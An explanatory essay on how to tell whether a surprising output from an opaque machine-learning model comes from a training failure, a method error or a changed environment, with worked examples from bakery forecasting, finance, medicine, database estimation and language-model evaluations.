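# Diagnosing a Surprising Output from an Opaque Model: Training Failure, Method Error or a Changed Environment

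## The possible explanations for an output nobody expected

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a chest X-ray, into an output, such as the probability of pneumonia. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a training objective, such as the average error on past examples, and run an algorithm called the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters step by step to make the objective small, or large if it is a reward. The data-generating process is whatever in the world produces the inputs and outcomes, including the patients, the X-ray machine and the doctors who record the diagnoses. In a formula with three parameters, a person can read what each one does. A neural network is called opaque, or a black box, because it may have billions of parameters, and no single one has a meaning that a person can check.

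Sometimes an opaque model gives an output that contradicts what informed people expected. Suppose a bakery chain trains a network to forecast how many loaves each shop will sell the next day. One shop usually sells 200, but one evening the network forecasts 40.

The cause may be a training failure, in which the optimiser did not reach a good solution to the problem the developers set. For example, the training run may have crashed halfway. The forecasts would then be poor even for the past days in the training data.

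Method error means that the developers set the wrong problem, through the objective, the data, the inputs or the class of model, so that even a good solution gives a wrong answer. The chain wants to know how much bread to bake, but its objective rewards matching past sales. If a faulty oven limited the shop to 40 loaves a day last month, and they sold out by nine each morning, a network that fits the sales records perfectly will forecast 40, and the shop will keep turning customers away.

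In an environment change, or distribution shift, the process that generates the data differs from the one on which the expectation or the model was based. For example, the council may have closed the road outside the shop on Monday, causing sales to collapse. The network's inputs include the last few days' sales, so its surprising forecast of 40 reflects the drop and is correct.

Two more mundane explanations need to be ruled out before any of these. The figure on the manager's screen may not be the network's output, because someone misread it or because software between the network and the screen altered it. Or the manager's expectation may have been wrong from the start, because he was thinking of Saturdays and tomorrow is a Tuesday, when the shop has never sold more than 50. Here too the output is right, but nothing in the world has changed, so a search for a recent event would find nothing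 or, worse, a coincidence that could be mistaken for the cause.

A wrong expectation is easier to catch in ordinary software than in a learned model. *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems* (Santhanam, 2020) attributes the difference to specifications. Developers of ordinary software know at design time what each component should do, and a defect is a departure from that. A learned function is built from data without such a specification, so people have to decide for themselves what counts as correct behavior, and they can get it wrong. For example, an image classifier that labels a few cats as dogs may be performing within its expected error rate.

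### Splitting the error into parts

Statistical learning theory has a standard way to divide a model's average error into parts that roughly correspond to the three explanations. The training examples come from a distribution P of inputs X and outcomes Y. A chosen loss assigns a number to the discrepancy between a prediction and the real outcome. The risk of a model f, written R_P(f), is its average loss over P.

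Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four functions. Call the best possible prediction rule f_best, and the best rule within the family that the developers chose (all networks of a certain shape, for instance) f_family. The member of that family with the lowest average loss on the actual training examples is f_sample. What the optimiser returned is f_trained. The excess error is then a sum:

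```
R_P(f_trained) − R_P(f_best)
    =  R_P(f_family)  − R_P(f_best)      approximation error
    +  R_P(f_sample)  − R_P(f_family)    estimation error
    +  R_P(f_trained) − R_P(f_sample)    optimisation error
```

Bottou and Bousquet average each term over random draws of the training set. When the model is used on data from a distribution Q that differs from the training distribution P, its error changes by a further term, R_Q(f_trained) − R_P(f_trained).

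Suppose the best possible rule (f_best) errs on 10% of cases, the best rule in the family (f_family) on 12%, the best rule on the sample on 15% and the trained model on 19%. In use, the trained model errs on 26%. Of the 16 points between 10% and 26%, approximation accounts for 2, estimation for 3, optimisation for 4 and deployment for 7. In practice, nobody can observe f_best or f_family, so the split can help organise a diagnosis but can't provide one.

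Optimisation error belongs to training failure, but some of it is often deliberate. The average loss on the training examples only approximates the risk, so minimising it very precisely gains little. Bottou and Bousquet argue that when computing time, rather than data, is the limit, a cruder optimiser can reach a lower total error by processing more examples. In their analysis of four algorithms on convex problems (those with a single minimum), the ones that update from one random example at a time were the worst optimisers but gave the best predictions on new data. Optimisation error can even be negative, when stopping a run early avoids fitting noise.

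Approximation and estimation error both belong to method error. Approximation error arises when the family is too narrow, and estimation error when it is too wide for the number of examples, although an unlucky sample also adds to estimation error. The match has a larger gap, because every term uses the loss that the developers chose and none measures whether that loss was the right one. In the bakery with the broken oven, all the terms could be zero. They also miss the error from leaving out an informative input, because that raises R_P(f_best), the baseline from which they are measured.

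The deployment term reflects a change in the environment, with one major exception. P and Q can differ in an unchanged environment if the developers collected an unrepresentative sample, which is a method error. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) treats biased sampling and a changing environment as the two most important causes of a difference between training and test data, and gives the example of social scientists who survey the students at their own university. A deployment term of zero also proves little about whether the environment changed, since a change that brings easier cases can offset one that brings harder ones.

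All of these quantities are averages, so they can all be small even when the model is badly wrong on the one output that caused the surprise.

### Types of shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors in two ways: P(X,Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y). P(Y|X) is the distribution of outcomes for a given input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) states the usual definitions in terms of these factors.

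| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A clinic takes in older patients; the risk at each age is as before |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Pneumonia spreads; it looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | P(X) | The same kinds of people apply for loans; more of them default |

Older papers use these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X) and others that defined it as no change in P(Y|X). Their own definitions depend on causation. Covariate shift occurs where the inputs determine the outcome, and label shift occurs where the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms.

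Label shift also alters P(Y|X). Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of people with pneumonia and 2% of people without it. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has it with probability 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.01998), or about 4%. If the prevalence rises to 5%, that probability rises to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.019), or about 70%. The right answer for an identical image has changed from "probably not" to "probably", even though the disease looks the same on an X-ray as it did before.

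In practice the factors change together, though it is convenient to define them separately. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought simultaneous changes were rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, treat combinations as the normal case, as does some recent theoretical work. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies a class of changes that amount to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. Even within that class, new inputs without their outcomes are not enough to identify which change took place. Tasche writes that without an assumption about the type of shift, such inputs do not allow any meaningful prediction of the new outcomes. A diagnostician who has only unlabelled inputs can therefore see that something has changed but still be unable to tell whether the model's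 answers remain right.

Once outcomes are known, the deployment term can itself be split. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the basic version, in which one part comes from the new mix of inputs (covariate shift) and the other from the new relation between inputs and outcomes (concept shift). To split the 7 points above, suppose the model errs on 10% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, and 70% of the training data were easy cases, for an error rate of 19%. If the share of easy cases falls to 60%, the error rate rises to 22%. If the relation then changes so that the model errs on half of the hard cases, the error rate reaches 26%. Covariate shift accounts for 3 of the 7 points and concept shift for 4.

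Cai and colleagues distinguish three possible explanations for a drop in the accuracy of a model that predicts whether people have jobs. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland might have more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict, more people of kinds that are rare in West Virginia, or the same kinds of people with different chances of having a job. If the chances differ, the remedy may be to collect new data from Maryland or to add an input that makes the relation between inputs and employment similar in both states. A changed environment and a method error can overlap as explanations, because when an unrecorded cause becomes more common, the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome shifts. One can then blame either the change in the environment or the method's omission of that cause.

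### Before the change or after it

A change in the environment has opposite consequences for a model trained before it and a model trained after it. *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) gives the example of airline pricing models that had learned from flight patterns, fuel costs and customer behaviour. In the covid-19 pandemic their outputs were out of date and the models became useless, and data scientists went back to traditional macroeconomic modelling.

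If a model's training data include a change in the environment, a surprising output may mean that the expectation is out of date. Traders long assumed that the possibility of riskless profit, or arbitrage, keeps the price of a derivative in line with that of its underlying asset. Cohen and colleagues recount that this relation broke down during the 2007–08 crisis because the standard calculation ignored the chance that the other party to a trade would fail to pay, so nobody could collect the apparent profit. A network trained on prices from those months could depart from the textbook relation and still describe the market correctly.

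A model trained before the environment changed can also be partly right, detecting the change but underestimating its size. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The classifier has not changed, so its inputs must have, and the jump is a sign of a real outbreak. Because the classifier was trained when pneumonia was rare, it should tend to predict no pneumonia in doubtful cases, so Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is above 5%.

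### Why the surprise does not identify its cause

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science, described the logical difficulty in the early twentieth century. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist always needs other theories as well, including theories of how the instruments work. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the other theories is false, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us", Duhem writes in *Physical Theory and Experiment*.

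Duhem's example is Foucault's measurement of the speed of light. Newton's theory that light consists of projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Many thought this refuted the theory, but the prediction had also relied on assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, and physicists could have rejected those assumptions instead.

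The bakery manager is in the same position. The forecast should be near 200 if training succeeded, the objective and data were right, the environment hasn't changed, the screen shows the network's real output, and the manager's idea of a normal day is sound. The forecast is 40, so at least one of these conditions is false, possibly several, but the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

The explanation for one surprise may not hold for the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two planets that strayed from their predicted orbits. For Uranus, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to discover Neptune in 1846. They tried the same with Mercury and postulated a planet called Vulcan, but it did not exist. The theory of gravity was wrong, and Einstein later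 explained Mercury's orbit.

Some explanations are still better than others. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that arguments of this kind confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable to believe. The manager could save any favoured explanation by adding enough assumptions, but a road closure in the council's records makes some of them much less plausible. Developers can also test explanations in a way that Duhem thought physicists could not. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer an illness from the state of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who takes the watch apart. Developers cannot take a network apart into meaningful pieces, but they can refit it with one ingredient changed and see whether it forecasts 40 again. Their inference still relies on the ingredients they left unchanged.

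### The same risks in finance

Cohen and colleagues describe how these problems arise for neural networks that price options (contracts whose value depends on the price of another asset) and hedge them, which means trading to offset the risk of holding them. They separate risks in the data from risks in the model. There is only one history of past prices, which includes few crises and may come from a calm period or from a time of old regulations. If that history no longer represents the market, the environment has changed. Other data risks are method errors. For example, old quotes recorded as live can make it look as if free profit is available, and a trading network may learn to pursue it.

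On the model side they compare networks with traditional handcrafted formulas under four headings.

- Structural risk: a handcrafted formula tends to be too simple for the market, while a network tends to fit accidents of its data. In the terms of the error split, the formula suffers more from approximation error and the network from estimation error.
- Sensitivity: a formula's output varies smoothly with its inputs. A network's can jump after a small change in one of them.
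- Adversarial attacks: a rival might contaminate the training data, or place orders whose only purpose is to move the network's output.
- Drift: when the market changes, a formula needs new values for a few parameters, and a network may need them for a great many.

Drift is another term for a changed environment, but structural risk covers both training failure and method error. Cohen and colleagues explain why these two are hard to separate in a neural network. Traditional modellers first choose a model and then fit it, often by solving a problem with a single best answer. Training a network does both at once. The problem has many good solutions, and the one training finds depends on the starting values and on random choices along the way. A strange price may therefore result from the developers' design or from chance in that particular training run.

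How much this matters depends on what the network does. If it only speeds up the calculation of a known pricing formula, developers can check its price against a slower conventional method. For a network that has learned a hedging strategy from market data or simulations, developers have no known correct answer to compare with, and they can't get one from its hidden layers because the parameters have no intuitive explanation.

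## Why the parameters of an opaque model do not show the fault

In some models a person can check each parameter against what they expect, and people often notice faults there first. For instance, transport researchers predict whether people will drive or take the train by giving each option a score called its utility. The score is a weighted sum of the option's attributes, with weights such as −0.1 per euro of cost and −0.02 per minute of travel, and people are more likely to choose the option with the higher score. These weights imply that travellers value saving a minute at 0.02/0.1 = 0.20 euros, or saving an hour at 12 euros.

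Economic theory provides expectations for such numbers. According to *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the weight on cost should be negative, the value of an hour should be close to the average wage, and agreement with these expectations is a necessary step towards validating the model. If the weight on cost is +0.1, the model implies that higher fares attract passengers, and the analyst has a short list of things to check. Someone may have entered the fares with the wrong sign, or the expensive trains may be more comfortable and the data may not include comfort.

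Option pricing offers a similar check. The Black–Scholes formula computes an option's price from a few quantities. Traders can observe all of them directly except the volatility, which measures how much the price of the underlying asset swings. They calibrate the formula by finding the volatility that reproduces the market price. For an option to buy a 100-euro share for 100 euros in three months, with interest rates at zero, a market price of about 4 euros implies a volatility of 20% a year, and about 7 euros implies 35%. If the calibrated volatility jumps from 20% to 35% overnight, the trader can immediately check the option's quoted price and the day's news for a cause. Cohen and colleagues point out that users can easily monitor the calibration of handcrafted models because these models have few parameters.

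Such checks require the model to be identifiable, meaning that no two settings of its parameters give the same predictions on all possible data. If a model is not identifiable, an analyst cannot say what a parameter's value means or calculate its standard error. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues write that choice modellers avoid such models for this reason. Neural networks are generally not identifiable.

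### Many sets of weights for one function

A network's hidden units are small calculations between the input and the output. Each one multiplies its inputs by incoming weights, adds the products together with a number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit's value then goes to the next layer, multiplied by an outgoing weight.

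Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 2, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. We then multiply the incoming weight and the bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10.

| | Original unit | Rescaled unit |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight, bias, outgoing weight | 2, −1, 3 | 20, −10, 0.3 |
| Contribution when the input is 2 | 3 × max(0, 3) = 9 | 0.3 × max(0, 30) = 9 |
| Contribution when the input is 1 | 3 × max(0, 1) = 3 | 0.3 × max(0, 10) = 3 |
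| Contribution when the input is 0 | 3 × max(0, −1) = 0 | 0.3 × max(0, −10) = 0 |

The two units also give the same output on every other input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule, which holds for any positive factor. A negative factor would not work, because it would switch the unit on for inputs where it used to be off.

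The order of the units in a layer is also arbitrary. If two units are swapped along with their weights, the sum that reaches the next layer stays the same. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts this redundancy as n free scaling factors and n! possible orders for a layer of n units. A layer of a hundred units has more than 10^157 possible orders.

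Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have further freedom of this kind. Their attention layers calculate how much each word should draw on each other word by comparing two lists of numbers, a query and a key, each produced by its own weight matrix. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that applying any invertible transformation to one matrix leaves the outputs unchanged if the matching inverse is applied to the other. If the lists have 64 entries, the transformation contains 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, which someone could choose almost at will without changing any output.

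*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that a quantity is a property of the chosen parameters, not of the function, if it changes while the function stays the same. An incoming weight of 20 among neighbours of about 2 may therefore not be a symptom of a fault.

Symmetry is only part of the obstacle. Rescaling leaves some combinations of weights unchanged, such as the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, which is 6 in both columns above. One could also put every network into a standard form by sorting and rescaling its units. For networks that use the smooth tanh function instead of the ReLU, Zhao and colleagues report theorems that, under certain conditions, the function determines the weights except for the order of the units and some signs. ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries. For example, a unit with an incoming weight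 of 0 outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, and no rescaling turns one of these units into the other.

Even in a standard form, a single weight would have no expected value to check against. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has two hidden units and always outputs x. Its output therefore rises with x, yet two of its four weights are −1. A sign check like the one for train fares would wrongly flag those two weights.

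### Different solutions, and behaviour spread over many weights

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how much a network's internals can vary without changing its output. They used two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix and then by another. Only the combined effect of the two matrices matters on the training data, so a vast set of weights is exactly optimal. When Braun and colleagues took a random walk through this set, the weights and the activity of the hidden units changed continuously while the output stayed the same.

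In one of their tasks, a network learned where various items belong in a hierarchy. They picked an optimal solution in which the hidden activity for the items forms the shape of an elephant when plotted. An analyst who studied that activity would learn nothing about the hierarchy. But among the optimal solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights, the pattern of similarities between the items is unique and depends only on the training data. The individual weights still vary between these solutions, because rotating the hidden activity leaves the similarities unchanged. Information may therefore survive in patterns across many units, which tools for reading a network's internals examine.

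Networks that fit the training data equally well can also disagree on new inputs, which is called underspecification. In that case, even a perfect record of past performance doesn't determine the function a network computes, let alone its weights.

The other difficulty is that no weight is solely responsible for a behaviour. A network repeatedly forms weighted sums of its inputs and transforms the results, which entangles the inputs with one another, as Cohen and colleagues describe. Suppose 1,000 hidden units feed the bakery's forecast, and it falls from 200 loaves to 40. If each unit contributes 0.16 loaves less than usual, together they account for the whole drop of 160, but none stands out. The manager would like to find the weight for "sales in the last three days", but the network has no such weight unless its designers put one there, as designers of physics-informed networks do with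 physical constants.

### One slope, three causes

Readable parameters do not settle the diagnosis, even in a model that simply predicts y as w times x. For example, everyone might expect the slope w to be 2 based on older data, but when the developers train the model on recent data, they get about 1.2.

For convenience, scale x so that the average of x² is 1. The objective is half the average squared error, which equals ½(w − s)² plus a constant, where s is the best-fitting slope in the training data. Its gradient, the rate at which the objective changes with w, is w − s. At the best w, the gradient is zero. At least three causes lead to the same surprise:

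```
(a) Training stopped too soon.   s = 2, start at w = 0, step size 0.2
        w:  0  →  0.40  →  0.72  →  0.976  →  1.18    (stop after 4 steps)

(b) The objective includes a ridge penalty, ½ × (2/3) × w², on large slopes.
        s = 2, full convergence:   w = 2 / (1 + 2/3) = 1.20

(c) The world changed.   s = 1.2 in recent data, no penalty, full convergence:
        w = 1.20
```

The first is a training failure, the second a method error and the third a change in the environment. In each case the developers can see from the parameter that the slope is too low, but its value doesn't show why, so they need further measurements.

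| Cause | Gradient of the full objective at the returned slope | Slope after a refit with no penalty | Slope from the same procedure on older data |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Stopped too soon | −0.82 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| (b) Ridge penalty | 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| (c) Changed data | 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

The refit removes the penalty and keeps everything else the same, including the number of steps, so it makes no difference in (a) or (c), which had no penalty.

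In case (b), a developer who forgets the penalty and computes the gradient of the squared error alone will get 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. This is almost the same as the −0.82 in the gradient column for case (a), so the developer could mistake case (b) for unfinished training.

Causes can also combine. If the slope in the data has fallen to 1.6 and the ridge penalty is 1/3 instead of 2/3, the model again returns 1.6/(4/3) = 1.2. Refitting without the penalty then gives 1.6, and refitting with the penalty on older data gives 1.5. Each refit closes only part of the gap to the expected 2.

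The table also does not show whether to call the cause a training failure or a method error. Training for four steps from zero shrinks the slope by 41%, and the penalty in (b) shrinks it by 40%. If the developers had deliberately chosen four steps to avoid fitting noise, the shortfall in (a) would be a method error, but every number in its row would be the same.

Replacing w with the product of two weights, u and v, makes the model a tiny two-layer network. A slope of 1.2 could then be 2 × 0.6 or 0.1 × 12, and neither weight on its own looks too low. With only two weights, a developer can multiply them to get the slope. In a large network, the practical way to find the slope is to raise x by 1 and record how much the output changes. But the developer first has to guess which of thousands of inputs to vary, because no single weight shows which slope is wrong.

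The gradient also becomes harder to interpret. If u and v both start at 0, the gradient is zero and training never changes them, even though the slope of 0 is as far from 2 as it was at the start of case (a). Braun and colleagues note that linear networks can have such zero-gradient points even when every true minimum is a best solution.

### Bugs and ordinary errors look alike

The lack of a first clue to the fault also matters in software engineering. Before a database runs a query, it estimates how many rows will match, because the fastest way to run the query depends on that number. *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2021) compared five new machine-learning methods for this task with nine traditional ones. When the data stayed fixed, the learned methods were generally more accurate.

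Traditional methods make errors that engineers can anticipate. Many of these methods assume that columns are independent. Suppose a table has a million customers, of whom 10% live in Paris and 10% have a Paris telephone code. A method that assumes independence will estimate that 1%, or 10,000 customers, are in both groups. The true number may be close to 100,000, since the two groups are mostly the same people. An engineer who sees this error knows which assumption caused it.

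Wang and colleagues argue that, with most of the learned methods, it is difficult to tell whether a large error on one query is a normal bad case or the result of a bug in the code or the training data. A bug can also go unnoticed, since a model may still train and pass all its tests when there is a mistake in the code that tunes its training settings. They did not measure how long engineers take to find such bugs, but one of their observations makes the argument more convincing. When they narrowed the range in a query from 320–800 to 340–740, the true number of matching rows fell, but the estimate from one method, based on an ensemble of decision trees, rose by 60.8%.

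If a narrower query gave a larger estimate in ordinary software, that would be good evidence of a bug. In a learned method it is weak evidence, because nothing in the training required a narrower query to give a smaller estimate. Wang and colleagues checked the learned methods against five logical rules, including this one and the rule that an impossible range should match no rows. Three methods broke four of the rules and another broke three. Only DeepDB, which adds and multiplies simple histograms, satisfied all five. A model can therefore break a logical rule even when its code, data and training run are in order, so a violation does not distinguish a faulty model from a sound one.

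### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

The best-known case of a readable model exposing a fault comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who survived.

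The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the general population's. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

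Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they receive intensive care and 20% would die at home, while the rate for everyone else is 11%. A model that predicts 5% for asthmatic patients matches the past records. If a hospital used it to decide whom to send home, the hospital would send asthmatic patients home first, and their death rate would rise to 20%.

In the terms used for the bakery, this is a method error. Training succeeded and the world had not changed, but the developers had trained the model to predict risk under existing care, when the decision depended on risk without that care. Whether this counts as an error depends on the use. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes a model with the same pattern as suitable for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

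The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have dealt with it by, for example, removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. They still decided against using the networks, because nobody could tell what else was wrong with them. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive more aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Switching the asthma input on and off for otherwise identical patients would have tested the suspicion about asthma, but it would not have helped with patterns nobody suspected. The project chose logistic regression for use on patients despite its lower accuracy. That model had learned the same misleading pattern, but the developers could correct it by changing one weight.

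Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 of the pneumonia patients to train a more flexible readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. It matched or beat the other methods they tried on this dataset, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression, and its developers could inspect every curve. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also assigned lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original researchers had missed these last two patterns even though they had used readable models, which shows that being able to read a model doesn't guarantee that someone will notice its faults.

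The curves also show a jump in predicted risk at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artefact of the model, and they propose training on another sample to see whether it persists. They suspect that an apparent fall in risk above age 100 comes from fitting noise, since the data contain very few people that old. As with the slope of 1.2, they could see exactly where the curve was odd but needed a refit to investigate why.

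### When readable coefficients mislead

Readable models may deserve less credit than this suggests, because their coefficients are often wrong about the world. Vowels (2021) demonstrates the problem with simulated data in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*. In the simulation, raising an input A by one unit raises the outcome by exactly 2, entirely through an intermediate variable. A background variable influences both A and the outcome. Vowels generated 5,000 cases and fitted ordinary linear regressions with different sets of inputs.

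| Inputs in the regression | Coefficient on A (true effect: 2) |
|---|---|
| A alone | 1.28 |
| A and the intermediate variable | −0.94 |
| All eight recorded variables | −0.01 |
| A and a variable that blocks the background influence | 2.00 |

More data would not correct the first three results. The 1.28 is close to the surprising slope in the earlier example, but none of the causes considered there explains it. The gradient is zero, there is no penalty to remove, and older data from the same process would give about 1.28 again. To get 2.00, the analyst has to know how the variables influence one another, and the coefficients don't contain that information.

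Correlated inputs cause a related problem. Suppose journey time and distance are almost proportional, and we choose units that make them nearly equal. If their coefficients should add up to 2, then 2 and 0 will fit the data about as well as 1 and 1, or 10 and −8. If the two inputs are identical, the model is no longer identifiable, and the split between the coefficients is as arbitrary as the scale of a ReLU unit.

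The objection is strongest against using coefficients to validate a model. The coefficient of 1.28 has the expected sign and would pass a casual check, although it is wrong by more than a third. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues themselves say that a choice model's parameters are meaningful only if the model and its theory are correct, so an expected sign cannot establish that the model and theory are correct.

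A regression coefficient can still help with diagnosis when it is a poor estimate of a causal effect. Vowels distinguishes between explaining a model's behaviour and interpreting its parameters as facts about the world. A coefficient of 1.28 may be a poor estimate of the causal effect of A, but it is exactly how much the regression's output rises when A rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. Two analysts who run the same regression on the same data will also get the same coefficient, provided the inputs are not perfectly correlated, so they can argue about what caused it. Two training runs of a network can produce different weights, so the weights do not give analysts a shared reference point.

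Transparent models have the smallest advantage over opaque ones when a developer tries to repair the fault. A developer can reverse the sign of the asthma weight in a logistic regression, but other inputs in the pneumonia data, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, tend to occur in the same patients. If intensive care lowered the death rate of those patients too, part of the misleading pattern would remain in the other weights.

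## First check whether the output is real and comes from the model

Because the parameters of an opaque model do not show what went wrong, a diagnosis has to start from the output. Retraining a large network can take weeks, so it makes sense to check first whether the network really produced the surprising output and whether the output means what it seems to mean. A diagnostician can do this in five steps, ordered roughly from least to most effort.

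1. Reproduce the output.
2. Estimate how much the result varies by chance.
3. Inspect the measurement, including the test items, the instructions and the grading.
4. Replay the same request through each layer of the serving system, which is the software, settings, prompts and hardware between a trained model and its user.
5. Undo recent changes one at a time.

### Reproducing the output

To reproduce the bakery's forecast of 40 loaves, a developer needs the inputs the network received that evening, the version of the network and its settings. A forecasting network normally does the same arithmetic every time, so the saved inputs should give 40 again, apart from tiny rounding differences. If they give 200, the network is probably sound, and the developer should check the software that displays the forecast. If they give 40, the developer should still compare the saved inputs with the shop's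 own records, because a till that failed to upload its sales would make demand appear to have collapsed.

Language models are harder to check by repeating the request. For each next token (a word or a piece of one), the model calculates a probability for every candidate, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. At other settings the same request can get different answers, so a single attempt is weak evidence. If a fault appears in 5% of responses, ten attempts will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), and it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

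### Estimating the noise

Suppose developers test a model on 500 questions each month, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. The standard error of the difference is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce.

```
standard error  =  √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500  +  0.77 × 0.23 / 500)  =  0.026
0.03 / 0.026    ≈  1.2 standard errors
```

If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about a quarter of the time. Analysts often require a gap of at least 2 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about 5% of the time. For a gap of 3 points to reach that level, each run needs about 1,500 questions. Even then, a real fall of 3 points would measure less than 2 standard errors in about half of comparisons, because the measured gap varies around 3 points.

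The formula assumes that each run draws fresh questions. If both runs use the same 500, a better test is to count the questions on which the result changed. Say 25 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, a net loss of 15 questions, or 3 points. If the model were unchanged, each of those 35 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the standard error of the net loss would be √35, or about 5.9. A loss of 15 is then about 2.5 standard errors. If 60 answers had gone from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, the net loss would be the same, but only about 1.5 standard errors. Developers who saved only the averages could not tell these cases apart.

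Monitoring many things at once also produces more false alarms. If the bakery chain tests 200 shops for a change at the 5% level, and nothing has changed in any of them, it should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of no alarm is about 1 in 28,500. An alarm from one shop is therefore weak evidence that something has changed there. The chain could test each shop at a level of 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but misses more of the small real changes. It could also retest the ten shops on fresh data, which would leave about half a false alarm on average. Statistical tests for changed inputs have the same problem. Differences between networks trained with different random seeds add further noise, which repeated testing of one network does not reveal.

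A public dispute in April 2026 shows how easily people skip this step. The operator of BridgeBench, a test of how often language models make things up, announced that the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. People widely shared the post as proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. According to VentureBeat, an outside researcher, Paul Calcraft, pointed out that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one had 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had moved from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of the larger swing seemed to come from a single result that nobody had repeated. Users may still have been right that something had changed, but this comparison wasn't evidence of it.

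### Inspecting the measurement

A difference too large for chance can still come from the measurement method. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, on identical questions. In one task, the models had to think step by step and then say whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply between March and June, and many readers concluded that the model had got worse.

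Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that the 500 numbers used to test whether GPT-4 could identify primes were all prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" while the June version almost always answered "composite". On a test made up entirely of primes, the March version's habit scores close to 100% and the June version's close to 0%, though neither habit requires any arithmetic. The March version often listed the right divisors to try and then said, without dividing, that none worked. A programming test had a similar flaw. It checked whether the whole output would run as a program, so the June version lost marks for adding explanatory text around its code.

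Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability from behaviour. A language model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, and developers then adjust its behaviour with cheaper rounds of fine-tuning. A different answer to one prompt is a change in behaviour. To show that the model has lost a capability, a tester would also have to try other prompts that might bring it out.

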